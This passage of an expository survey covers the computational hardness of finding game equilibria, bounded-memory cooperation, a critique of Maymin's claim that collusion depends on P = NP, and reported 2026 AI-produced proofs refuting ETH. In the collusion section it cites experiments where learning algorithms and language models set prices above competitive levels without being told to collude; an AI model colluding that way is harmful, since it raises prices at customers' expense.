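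Agents may instead try to learn an equilibrium by playing. In table games, no-regret learners quickly approach a coarse correlated equilibrium even if each of them learns independently. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether this is also true in Markov games that the agents play in repeated episodes of fixed length. They proved that it is not, if PPAD problems are hard:

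- With two players whose plans depend only on the current state and the time left, no polynomial-time algorithm can always produce a series of independent plans that leaves both players with little regret.
- With three players, the same is true even if their plans can depend on everything that has happened in the episode. This result also assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems quickly.

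Both results hold even if a central program knows the whole game and chooses every player's plans. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes required can grow exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power the agents have.

The proof builds a one-shot game into the Markov game, drawing on the techniques of Borgs and colleagues. Suppose that the agents have played 1,000 episodes and have little regret. Their record of play is then an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, but the players' actions are linked only by which of the 1,000 sets of plans is in use. This takes at most ten bits to specify, so a player who watches the others early in an episode can soon predict their later moves about as well as if it knew their plans. From then on, the others' actions are in effect independent. If nobody can gain by deviating even then, the players must at some point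 be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

Shared random numbers remove the obstacle here too. Foster and colleagues describe an existing method called V-learning, in which agents first learn independently and then use shared random bits to turn what they have learned into a coarse correlated equilibrium. Another method lets agents learn efficiently without shared randomness, but it guarantees low regret only against plans that ignore what happened earlier in the episode, and an agent that remembers can often do better than any such plan. If the number of players is fixed, the agents can also learn the payoffs and effects of every action in a polynomial number of episodes. Even then, they cannot quickly compute independent plans with low regret in every such game, but with shared randomness they can compute and play a coarse correlated equilibrium.

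## Bounded strategies: when limits help cooperation and when they hinder it

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation when nobody knows which round will be the last. If the players do know, as in a contract with a fixed end date, the threat stops working. Limits on the players' memory can restore cooperation in such games, so agents may lose a reason to cooperate as they become more capable. Other limits hinder cooperation, for example by making it hard to work out a good response to another agent's strategy.

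### Counting back from the last round

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who cooperated for 100 rounds would get 300 points each. But since both know that round 100 is the last, the usual reasoning backward from the final round leads them to defect in every round, and each gets only 100.

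No other equilibrium does better. In the last round where a player might still cooperate, that player could gain by defecting instead. The other player could not punish this, because it was going to defect in every later round anyway. A trusted source of signals does not help, because every correlated equilibrium also leads to constant defection, as Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. People in experiments nonetheless cooperate to some extent.

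### Machines that cannot count

This reasoning assumes that players can follow any plan, however complicated. A full plan for 100 rounds specifies a move for each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences of the opponent's earlier moves. Game theorists therefore began to study players whose plans must run on a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

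The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301. A machine needs 100 states to do this, one for each round. While it cooperates, tit-for-tat cooperates too, so the machine receives the same input every round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop and never defect.

If every machine must have at least two states but fewer than 100, no machine can score more than 300 against tit-for-tat, so it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* state the general rule for *n* rounds and machines with fewer than *n* states. The rule depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5, a 50-state machine that defected in every 50th round would score 301 against tit-for-tat, so machines would have to be limited to fewer than 50 states to preserve the equilibrium.

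Cooperation can also survive between machines large enough to count the rounds, as Abraham Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His result holds for any whole number *k*, provided the number of rounds *T* is large enough for that *k*. If both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*ᵏ states, some mixed-strategy equilibrium gives each player a payoff within 1/*k* of the payoff from constant cooperation. For example, if *k* = 3 and a million rounds is long enough, the machines may have anything from 100 to 10¹⁸ states.

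Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis relaxed the upper limit in 1994. As Neyman describes their result, only the smaller machine needs a limit. Its number of states, *m*, must grow without bound as the game's length, *T*, increases, but (log *m*)/*T* must tend to zero. The result applies to any two-player game whose payoffs are fractions, and to any cell of the payoff table that gives both players more than their punishment levels.

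Their proof keeps the machines too busy to count:

1. Each player begins with a random series of moves, which serves as its "business card".
2. The players spend a few rounds evening out any difference in their scores.
3. They then alternate between long stretches of cooperation and short tests, in which each plays back a combination of the two cards. If either fails a test or deviates in any other way, the other defects for the rest of the game.

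A machine with a million states can distinguish about a million cards, each 20 moves long, but if it uses all its states to store a card, it has none left to track the round. To do both in a 1,000-round game, it would need about a billion states.

Memory limits do not guarantee cooperation. In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman shows that under similar limits, long finite games have nearly the same equilibrium payoffs as infinitely repeated ones, including the low payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

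### How much memory undoes cooperation

Much larger machines bring back constant defection. Neyman notes that for every game there is a constant *c* such that, if every machine has at least e^(*cT*) states, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as those of players with no limits. In the 100-round game, about 10³⁰ states are enough, one for each sequence of moves the opponent might have made.

That many states require very little computer memory. A memory of *b* bits can be in 2ᵇ different states, so 100 bits, or 13 bytes, are enough. Measured in bits, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's condition requires one of the players to have far less than one bit of memory per round. An AI agent that can keep a record of the game does not meet this condition, so even agents with very modest capabilities lose this reason to cooperate.

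Even players limited to small machines would have an incentive to use larger ones. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, call the 1994 theorem fragile because a player with a larger machine can earn more. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such cooperation works by "exhausting" the machine with a complicated pattern of play, and that this pattern collapses if noise changes some of the moves.

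Capable agents may have other reasons to cooperate in a finite game. Against tit-for-tat in the 100-round game, counting the rounds perfectly raises a player's total only from 300 to 301. The economist Roy Radner argued in the 1970s that players who ignore gains that small can cooperate throughout.

*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), by David Kreps and colleagues, shows that players' uncertainty about each other's options, motives or behaviour can also make cooperation rational. For example, if Column might be a committed tit-for-tat player, Row has a reason to cooperate until near the end of the game. Agents that could inspect each other's code might lose this uncertainty. Inspection would help them trust each other's promises, but it could remove a reason to cooperate when they have made none.

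Evolution does not reliably preserve cooperation either. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar attributes the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's well-known simulation to limits on which strategies could take part. In Nachbar's own simulations of the finitely repeated game, cooperation could flourish for a long time, but defectors eventually wiped it out.

Differences in memory can matter too, but only if they are extreme. Suppose two machines play matching pennies forever, and the smaller one has *n* states. It can choose *n* moves at random and keep repeating them. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that a larger machine gains almost nothing from its extra memory as long as the logarithm of its size is small compared with *n*. A machine with somewhat more than 2ⁿ states, however, can learn to predict the smaller one and win nearly every round. It could then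 threaten a harsher punishment than the folk theorem assumes and so impose worse terms on the smaller machine.

This matters for few real agents. A machine with 40 bits of memory has about 10¹² states, so an opponent would need about 10¹² bits, or 140 gigabytes, to predict it. Predicting a machine with ten bytes of memory would take about 10²⁴ bits.

### When memory has a cost

A limit on memory can support cooperation, but even a slight preference for using less memory can destroy it. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Ariel Rubinstein (1986), studies an infinitely repeated game in which players choose finite automata to play for them. (Aviad Rubinstein, who proved the lower bounds for approximate equilibria, is a different person.) Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Players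 care first about their average payoff, but if two machines earn the same, players prefer the one with fewer states. They can switch machines during the game.

Suppose both players use a machine that cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. If nobody defects, neither machine uses its punishment state, so each player can simplify their machine by removing that state. But a machine without it always cooperates, so the other player can exploit it. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. Ariel Rubinstein proves that steady mutual cooperation cannot be a solution of this game.

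The players can either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other. In the simplest version of turn-taking, each machine defects until the other cooperates, then cooperates once and returns to defecting. One machine starts in its cooperating state. Each player averages 1, half of what mutual cooperation would give. Turn-taking is stable because the state that carries out the threat is also used in normal play, so neither player can simplify its machine by removing that state without disrupting normal play.

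The result depends on the details of the model. Ariel Rubinstein points out that some machines use their punishment state in the opening rounds and then cooperate. These machines form an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and fail his test only because the players could remove the state after those rounds. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that if memory is costly and players can choose their machines at random, the full range of folk-theorem payoffs is again possible in equilibrium. A player who thinks the other might defect, even by mistake, also has a reason to keep a threat that costs almost nothing.

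Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, simulated the evolution of such machines in a finite game. Populations that began by defecting often came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when larger machines were penalized, but not when switching between states was penalized, so the effect of a computing penalty depends on what it applies to.

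### Working out the best reply

The automata models do not include the work of finding a good machine. That work is easy against a single known automaton. The opponent's states and the transitions between them form a graph, and the player looks for the loop with the highest average payoff. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma above, the loops against tit-for-tat average 3 for constant cooperation, 2 for alternating between cooperation and defection, and 1 for constant defection.

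Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a best reply to finite automata in a repeated game when the number of opponents is fixed, but that the problem is NP-hard when the number can grow. The algorithm has to account for every combination of the opponents' states, and ten opponents with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combinations.

Ben-Porath proved in 1990 that even a single opponent can make the problem NP-hard if it chooses its machine at random. An opponent built from a logical formula shows why. It secretly picks one of the formula's clauses at random, then cooperates for one round per variable while the player sets each variable to true by cooperating or false by defecting. If these values satisfy the clause, the opponent cooperates forever; otherwise, it defects forever. The player can expect a long-run average payoff of 4 only by finding values that satisfy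 every clause.

A fairly good reply to this opponent is still easy to find. If each clause contains three different variables, random moves satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average. Always defecting after those moves then gives an expected long-run average payoff of 3.625.

If opponents can be arbitrary computer programs, there may be no computable best reply. Vicki Knoblauch proved this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 1994, and John Nachbar and William Zame proved it in 1996 for a large class of repeated games with discounting. This result is easiest to understand when players care only about their long-run average payoff.

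The opponent uses a numbered list of all possible computer programs. Rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are tests about programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, respectively. In each test, the player must choose a move that the program would not output if given its own number as input. The opponent cooperates while running all the programs in the background, a few steps at a time. It defects forever if a program ever outputs the move the player chose for it, or if the player defects in any round without a test.

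Some sequence of choices passes every test and earns an average of 3, but no program can compute such a sequence. Any program that did would be on the opponent's list, and when run on its own number it would output the same move that the player chose in that test. The opponent would eventually discover the match and defect forever, leaving the player with an average of at most 1. More computing power does not help, because the proof applies to every program.

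Discounting removes most of the practical difficulty. With γ = 0.9, the rounds after the 44th carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a 44-round plan is enough for a nearly best reply. Finding that plan still means comparing about 10¹³ sequences of moves, unless the structure of the opponent's program allows a shortcut.

These opponents are contrived, and an agent that wants others to cooperate has no reason to imitate them. It can choose a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which has an obvious best reply. The results matter more for agents that must deal with whatever program they meet, including programs designed to be hard to analyse.

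### When thinking has a price

Halpern and Pass developed a model in which each player chooses a program, and the computation it uses reduces the player's payoff. In one of their examples, a single player is asked whether a large number is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Under standard game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. But if the number is long enough, most people would take the safe dollar, because the extra dollar isn't worth the computation.

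Games with computation costs may have no equilibrium. Suppose two players play rock–paper–scissors for a stake of 1. A program that always plays the same move costs 0.01 to run, and one that randomises costs 0.02. Against any opponent, some fixed move earns at least as much as randomising and costs less, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them would do better to switch. Nash's theorem does not apply because it assumes that randomising is free.

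The failure is minor in this example. If both players randomise evenly, each can gain only 0.01 by switching to a fixed move, so they are very close to equilibrium. A larger penalty for randomising could make the failure more serious.

A small penalty for computation can also support cooperation in a finite game. Suppose that players discount the future, and that counting rounds slightly reduces a player's payoff but the memory needed for tit-for-tat does not. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an extra point in round 100 is worth about 0.00003 at the start, so even a penalty of 0.0001 for keeping count outweighs it, and tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself.

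This reason to cooperate holds up better than a fixed memory limit as technology improves. If counting takes a thousandth of the effort, the game needs to be only about 66 rounds longer for the last-round gain to be too small to justify counting. In a short game, however, capable agents would still benefit from counting.

### Agents with slightly different computing power

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, claim that AI agents with slightly different computing power can always reach a stable outcome, while agents with identical power may not. In their model, each of two players commits in advance to a block of moves and repeats it forever, so neither can react to the other. A player's computing power is the exact length of its block.

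Suppose two players, Row and Column, repeatedly play matching pennies, where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and Row wins if the coins match. Row repeats the block heads, tails, and Column repeats the block heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each move in Row's block meets each move in Column's block exactly once, so each pair of moves occurs as often as if the players had chosen independently. Row wins half the time but could win two thirds of the time by always showing tails, a gain of 1/6 per round. Longer blocks, suitably chosen, can make this gain arbitrarily small.

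If both blocks have the same length, each player could switch to a block that beats the other's in every round. At least one of them currently wins no more than half the time, so switching would gain that player at least 1/2.

Li and Deng's theorem concerns block lengths that grow without limit while the difference between them becomes negligible relative to their size. The players can then reach an equilibrium in every two-player game exactly when, from some point on, the two lengths are never equal. This result depends on requiring players to use their full block lengths. If they may use shorter blocks, the player with the longer block in matching pennies can switch to the length of the other's block and win every round. As a result, some player can always gain at least 1/3.

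The instability between identical agents arises only if they cannot randomise. If each player secretly chose its block by tossing coins, the other could expect to win only half the time, whatever the lengths. Ben-Porath's theorem uses random repeating sequences in this way. AI agents can easily obtain random numbers, so two identical systems need not be unstable for this reason.

The theorem also has little bearing on trade or cooperation. Li and Deng use "no trade" to mean that the players have reached a Nash equilibrium, and "trade" to mean that they keep adjusting their strategies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma under their rules, constant mutual defection is an equilibrium for any block lengths, but cooperation is not, because the players cannot react to each other and so cannot retaliate.

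### Does collusion depend on P = NP?

Firms that agree to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Maymin (2026) argues in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* that only a lack of computing power prevents this. To collude, firms must choose their prices, detect cheating and punish it. He presents proofs that each task is NP-hard, while a firm can quickly compute its best price in ordinary competition. If P = NP, patient firms could carry out all three tasks and sustain collusion. If P ≠ NP, he argues, cheating goes undetected and prices fall to the competitive level. He concludes that AI is pushing markets towards collusion.

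Despite the title, the second half of the argument needs more than P ≠ NP. NP-hardness means only that no fast method detects cheating in every possible market, including very contrived ones. Maymin therefore also assumes that no fast program can detect cheating in the particular market noticeably better than a coin toss. He argues that nearly all complex markets satisfy this assumption because the easy ones have special structure, but admits he has not proved that his list of easy structures is complete. Nobody knows how to derive this kind of typical hardness from P ≠ NP.

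The assumption is also incomplete. If all the firms have kept to the agreement, a program that always answers that nobody cheated is never wrong. The assumption could therefore hold only for some mixture of honest and dishonest behaviour, and Maymin does not specify one.

His proof that detection is hard has a more serious problem. He assumes that after each round every firm sees all the prices and quantities, but not the state of demand. The proof turns a logical formula into a market with one firm for each clause, where the state of demand assigns true or false to each variable. All the firms agree to charge one fixed price, and each sells an extra unit if the assignment satisfies its clause. When every firm sells the extra unit, deciding whether any state of demand could explain the sales means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

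But the firms do not need to explain the sales to detect cheating. They agreed on one price and can see what everyone charged, so they only need to check whether any firm charged less.

The same problem affects his claim that every agreement allows profitable, undetectable cheating. The proof relies on a price between those that the agreement sets for different states of demand. A fixed-price agreement sets only one price, so no such price exists. A fixed price is a natural choice for firms that cannot observe demand, because they cannot make their prices depend on it directly.

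Nor do the firms need to compute the harshest punishment. They can threaten to go back to competitive prices, which Maymin himself argues are easy to find. His own two-firm example shows how this could work. Each firm sells *a* units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. The value of *a* is 10 or 4 with equal probability, and each unit costs 1 to make. (Maymin prints competitive prices of about 5 and 2.5 for the two states, but his formula gives 7.33 and 3.33.) Suppose the firms must set their prices before they know *a*:

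| | Price | Expected profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 5.33 | 18.8 each |
| Both collude | 7.50 | 21.1 each |
| One firm undercuts the colluding price | 5.88 | 23.8 for that firm |

If undercutting leads both firms to compete in every later round, colluding is worthwhile when γ is at least about 0.53. Each firm can detect cheating by looking at its rival's price, whether or not P = NP.

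Cheating is harder to detect when firms can offer secret discounts, which the economist George Stigler considered the main difficulty in collusion. A firm whose sales fall must judge whether demand is weak or a rival is cheating. Maymin argues that patient firms can still sustain partial collusion with any fast test that is right more than half the time. Computational hardness would protect customers only if even rough statistical tests failed in most markets.

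Maymin cites experiments in which learning algorithms and language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and a study of German petrol stations in which algorithmic pricing raised margins by 9%. He sees these results as early signs that AI is overcoming a computational barrier. They fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that sellers can see each other's prices and respond quickly to price cuts.

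## The unproven assumptions, and AI systems' claims against them

Most hardness results about equilibria depend on unproven assumptions. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had refuted one of these assumptions, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). If they are right, a few lower bounds become slightly weaker. The NP-hardness and PPAD-completeness results would still hold because they do not depend on ETH.

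### How the assumptions depend on one another

P ≠ NP is the weakest of the assumptions, because each of the others implies it. In an End of the Line instance whose nodes are 100-bit strings, a computer could find a solution by determining whether any solution starts with 0, fixing the first bit accordingly, and repeating this for each remaining bit. Proposed solutions are quick to check, so if P = NP, a computer could do each of the 100 steps quickly. PPAD problems would therefore be easy, and the same procedure would find planted cliques and secret encryption keys.

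The converse is not known to hold, so a proof that P ≠ NP would show that finding the best equilibrium is hard, but would not settle whether finding any equilibrium at all is hard. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Scott Aaronson responded that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that no human mathematician had checked its proof.

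The exponential hypotheses are stronger. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states ETH as the hypothesis that, for some constant *c* > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in 2^(*cn*) steps, even ignoring polynomial factors. PPAD-ETH is a similar hypothesis about End of the Line, with a weaker lower bound on the exponent. If the circuits have total size *n*, the exponent must be at least *n* divided by some power of log *n*.

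PPAD-ETH also implies a limit on how fast 3-SAT can be solved. The statement "this node is an end, and it is not the known start" translates into a 3-SAT formula with a few variables for each gate in the circuits. An algorithm that solved formulas with *n* variables in 2 to the power *n*^0.9 steps would therefore also refute PPAD-ETH.

Unlike the other assumptions, the planted clique conjecture concerns random graphs. Nobody has derived it from ETH or the hardness of PPAD, or derived either of those from it.

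| Assumption | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| None | Approximate Nash equilibria can require a great deal of communication or very many payoff queries |
| P ≠ NP | No fast method finds the best Nash equilibrium of every table game, or a better-than-worst coarse correlated equilibrium of every succinct game |
| PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm | No fast method finds a precise Nash equilibrium of every two-player table game, or an equilibrium of every three-player repeated game |
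| PPAD-ETH | Finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time for some constant ε |
| ETH | Finding an ε-equilibrium with nearly the best welfare takes roughly quasi-polynomial time when ε is small |
| Planted clique conjecture | The same problem has no polynomial-time algorithm for any constant ε below ½ |
| PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, with PPAD hard | No fast method finds a moderately precise correlated equilibrium, listed explicitly, in every game with long plans and linear payoffs |
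| Secure public-key encryption | Players with limited computing power *can* quickly find an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players |

### Evidence from cryptography

Decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm are one reason to think PPAD problems are hard. Cryptographers have added another by finding ways to generate End of the Line instances that nobody could solve quickly without also breaking a cryptographic system. Translating these instances into games gives a way to generate hard games, whereas a worst-case result implies only that hard games exist.

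Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen described one such method in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (2015), building on unpublished work from 2004 by Abbott, Kane and Valiant. It uses a line of, say, 2¹⁰⁰ numbered points, each with a stamp computed from its number and a secret key. A program takes a point's number and stamp, checks the stamp, and returns the next point's number and stamp. Anyone can follow the line one point at a time, but skipping ahead requires the key.

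The key is inside the program, so the method needs *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Reaching the end then takes about 10³⁰ steps. End of the Line also requires a way to step backwards. The walker can do this by storing about a hundred earlier points in a pattern Charles Bennett devised for reversible computing.

In 2015 nobody knew how to build this kind of obfuscation from standard assumptions. Later methods replaced the obfuscated program with a long computation that includes a proof that it was done correctly. One such computation repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*, the product of two primes. Starting from 2 with *N* = 77, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on. If *N* is large and its factors are secret, nobody knows how to find the result of a trillion squarings much faster than by doing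 them all.

Each node on the line now holds a step number, the current result and a short proof that the result is correct. Without the proof, anyone could present the last step number with a made-up result as the end of the line. In an interactive proof, a sceptic asks random questions and the prover answers them. The *Fiat–Shamir method* replaces the questions with the output of a hash function applied to the conversation so far, so the proof becomes a single string that anyone can check. Whoever finds the end of the line has either finished the computation or forged a proof. *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat–Shamir* (Choudhuri and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of this construction in which the computation counts the solutions of a formula.

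At first, researchers had to assume that nobody could forge these proofs. Lattice-based results derive this from the hardness of *learning with errors* (LWE). LWE is the problem of finding secret whole numbers from many linear equations, modulo a fixed number, when each equation has a small random error added. Ordinary elimination would find the numbers if there were no errors, but it adds the errors together until they are too large to recover the numbers.

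*PPAD Is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (Bitansky and colleagues, 2022) assumes that LWE and iterated squaring are both hard. Later work drops the assumption about iterated squaring. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2026 paper called *PPAD hardness from SIS*, where SIS stands for short integer solution, another lattice problem. For suitable parameters, a fast algorithm for SIS would also break LWE, so the hardness of SIS is a safer assumption than the hardness of LWE.

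Lattice problems matter because quantum computers could break the squaring version. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors large numbers quickly, and anyone who knows the factors of *N* can find the result without doing every squaring. For *N* = 7 × 11 = 77, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 30 powers. Squaring 2 a thousand times gives 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and that exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by 30, which is 16. The answer is the remainder of 2¹⁶ after division by 77, which is 9.

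No known quantum algorithm solves LWE or SIS in polynomial time, and in 2024 the US standards agency NIST adopted lattice-based encryption as protection against quantum computers. If these problems are hard for quantum computers, and the translations into games also work against quantum solvers, even a quantum computer cannot quickly find a Nash equilibrium in every game.

If LWE is hard, it provides public-key encryption, which the players in a three-player repeated game can use to coordinate punishments in secret. So the assumption that helps make an ordinary equilibrium of such a game hard to find also makes an approximate one easy to find, as long as no player can break the encryption.

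### The claims that ETH is false

OpenAI's preprint is dated 17 October 2026 and was revised on 25 October, the day before the public announcement. Anthropic announced its own result a few hours after OpenAI. According to the Polish news site Interia, both companies' models produced nearly identical proofs on 16 October.

Both algorithms count the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has one. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), where *n* is the number of variables. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of *n*, OpenAI's exponent falls to a constant times *n*/√(log *n*). Since √(log *n*) grows without limit, this exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive constant *c*, which is enough to refute ETH.

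*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method using a small example with three variables and the clauses "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both clauses. Because both clauses contain variable 2, one can't get this total by counting the solutions of each clause separately and multiplying.

The method replaces variable 2 in the second clause with a blend, (1 − *T*) times variable 2 plus *T* times variable 3. The count then becomes a polynomial in *T*, in this case 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second clause mentions only variable 3, so the formula splits in two and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm uses this value and the slope of −2 to recover the true count at *T* = 0, which is 5. Large formulas do not split so cleanly, and the slopes take a lot of computation, so the saving is small.

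OpenAI's proof guarantees almost nothing for any formula a person could write down. Dias and Lima traced the proof's constants for random 3-SAT formulas at the density where solutions typically disappear. They found that the guaranteed running time beats trying every assignment only when the number of variables, written in binary, has more than 500 billion digits. That is hard to reconcile with an analysis cited by Interia, which says the algorithm overtakes trying every assignment at ten million variables. The algorithm might do better than its guarantee.

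Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper does, but one that still refutes ETH. A Lean check makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but people must still confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, for example that it counts running time in the usual way.

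Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are helping to organise an independent review of the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted ETH. In an AFP interview carried by The Standard (2026), Williams said he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo said he would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking. According to Interia, the reviewers plan open working groups, a version of the proof that people can follow, and an online conference before the end of 2026. Williams also criticised OpenAI for choosing the proof's examiners itself instead of asking academics to appoint a committee.

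In early November the technology site ShiftDelete ran the headline *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), and in early December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described the results as claims. Some specialists already treat the disproof as settled. Brunner and colleagues write that ETH is false. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the speedup to any problem whose solutions a computer can check, with a running time that is subexponential in the time the check takes.

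On 29 October *WIRED* published a report by Isabella Ward headlined *An AI breakthrough has made decades of computer science research 'irrelevant'*. According to NDTV's summary, the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov thought roughly 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination. Brunner and colleagues dispute the headline and show that many bounds based on ETH need only a small change.

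### What would change without ETH

NP-hardness and PPAD-completeness would not change, because they rest on polynomial-time translations between problems and the new running times are still far from polynomial. Some exact searches would become faster in principle. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set among the problems that would be solved faster. Picking the largest group of mutually compatible agents for a joint project is an Independent Set problem. The speed-up is not known to extend to several problems in which the chosen group must also form a connected network.

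PPAD-ETH survives OpenAI's algorithm more narrowly. Translating End of the Line into 3-SAT and running the algorithm would solve it with an exponent of about *n*/√(log *n*), where *n* is the size of the circuits. A version of PPAD-ETH that required an exponent of *cn* would now be false, but Deng and colleagues point out that the original wording already allows for savings of this size. Rubinstein's quasi-polynomial lower bound for finding an ε-equilibrium, which assumes PPAD-ETH, is therefore unaffected.

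The bounds on finding an ε-equilibrium with nearly the best welfare do lose the support they had from ETH. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990, and prove it equivalent to the claim that, for every constant δ > 0, 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2 to the power *n*^(1−δ) steps. The new algorithms do not contradict this claim, because *n*/√(log *n*) eventually exceeds *n*^(1−δ) for every δ > 0.

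Brunner and colleagues' general theorem covers translations that take subexponential time, which these bounds need, though they do not discuss equilibria. If *n* is now the number of actions in the resulting game, the formula has about *m* = (log₂ *n*)² variables. If 3-SAT takes at least 2 to the power *m*^(1−δ) steps, finding the equilibrium takes at least about 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)^(2−2δ), which is *n* raised to the power (log₂ *n*)^(1−2δ).

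Under ETH, the exponent was close to log₂ *n*. For a million actions, that is about 20, while the new exponent with δ = 0.05 is about 15, ignoring constants. The new bound is weaker but still rules out polynomial-time algorithms.

A much faster algorithm for 3-SAT would remove the bound. If 3-SAT took only 2 to the power √*m* steps, the calculation would give a polynomial in *n*. An algorithm about that fast would also remove Rubinstein's bound, because End of the Line translates into 3-SAT with little increase in size.

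The methods behind the October claims seem unlikely to get that far without new ideas. Dias and Lima prove that one form of OpenAI's method needs at least 2^(*c*√*m*) steps, for some constant *c* > 0, on typical random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, so at best it would only just reach that point. Their proof does not cover the sharper forms of the method. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) proves that a class of algorithms including Anthropic's can reduce the exponent by at most a logarithmic factor on certain inputs.

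The claims do not directly affect the results that assume the planted clique conjecture. Checking every group of about log *n* nodes in a graph with *n* nodes takes only quasi-polynomial time, far less than the new algorithms would need. For the same reason, the new algorithms do not speed up the sampling search for an ε-equilibrium of a table game. Impagliazzo told AFP that the current result does not threaten security, though future extensions might require stronger encryption.

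### The claimed proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

OpenAI's other claim would strengthen the hardness results. It concerns the original PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which also requires the translation from PPAD problems into circuits with a few failing gates to be *quasilinear*, meaning it enlarges the problem by only logarithmic factors. If a translation turned a problem of size *m* into one of size *N* = *m*², a lower bound of 2ᵐ on the running time would shrink to 2 to the power √*N*. A quasilinear translation would keep the exponent close to *N*.

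An OpenAI preprint reports a proof of this stronger version. If the proof is correct, finding moderately precise correlated equilibria in games with long plans and linear payoffs is PPAD-hard without any further conjecture, at least when the answer must list every combination of plans. Golowich's near-optimal lower bounds for the sampling search should then hold assuming only PPAD-ETH.

Anagnostides and colleagues are nevertheless waiting for human experts to verify OpenAI's proof, and *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which concerns a way of allocating goods through a market with artificial money, also keeps the conjecture as a hypothesis. Keeping it loses little, because the conditional theorems are true even if the proof fails, and the condition can be dropped if the proof holds up. Anagnostides and colleagues do not reject AI-generated mathematics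 in general, since they built another proof in the same paper on GPT-6 Astra's idea.

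## How often games are hard in practice

Even if all these assumptions hold, they imply only that some games are hard. Nearly all the games agents face might still be easy. Theorists study how common hard games are in two ways. In *random-case* analysis, they draw every payoff at random and ask how hard a typical game is. In *smoothed* analysis, they start from the hardest game an adversary can choose, add a little random noise to every payoff, and ask how hard the noisy game is.

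Large random two-player games usually have an equilibrium that is easy to find. Adding random noise to the payoffs of a hard game, however, does not always make it easy. In experiments, solvers do well on most kinds of games but struggle when the players' interests are strongly, though not completely, opposed. Simple learning methods also tend to fail in these games.

### Random games

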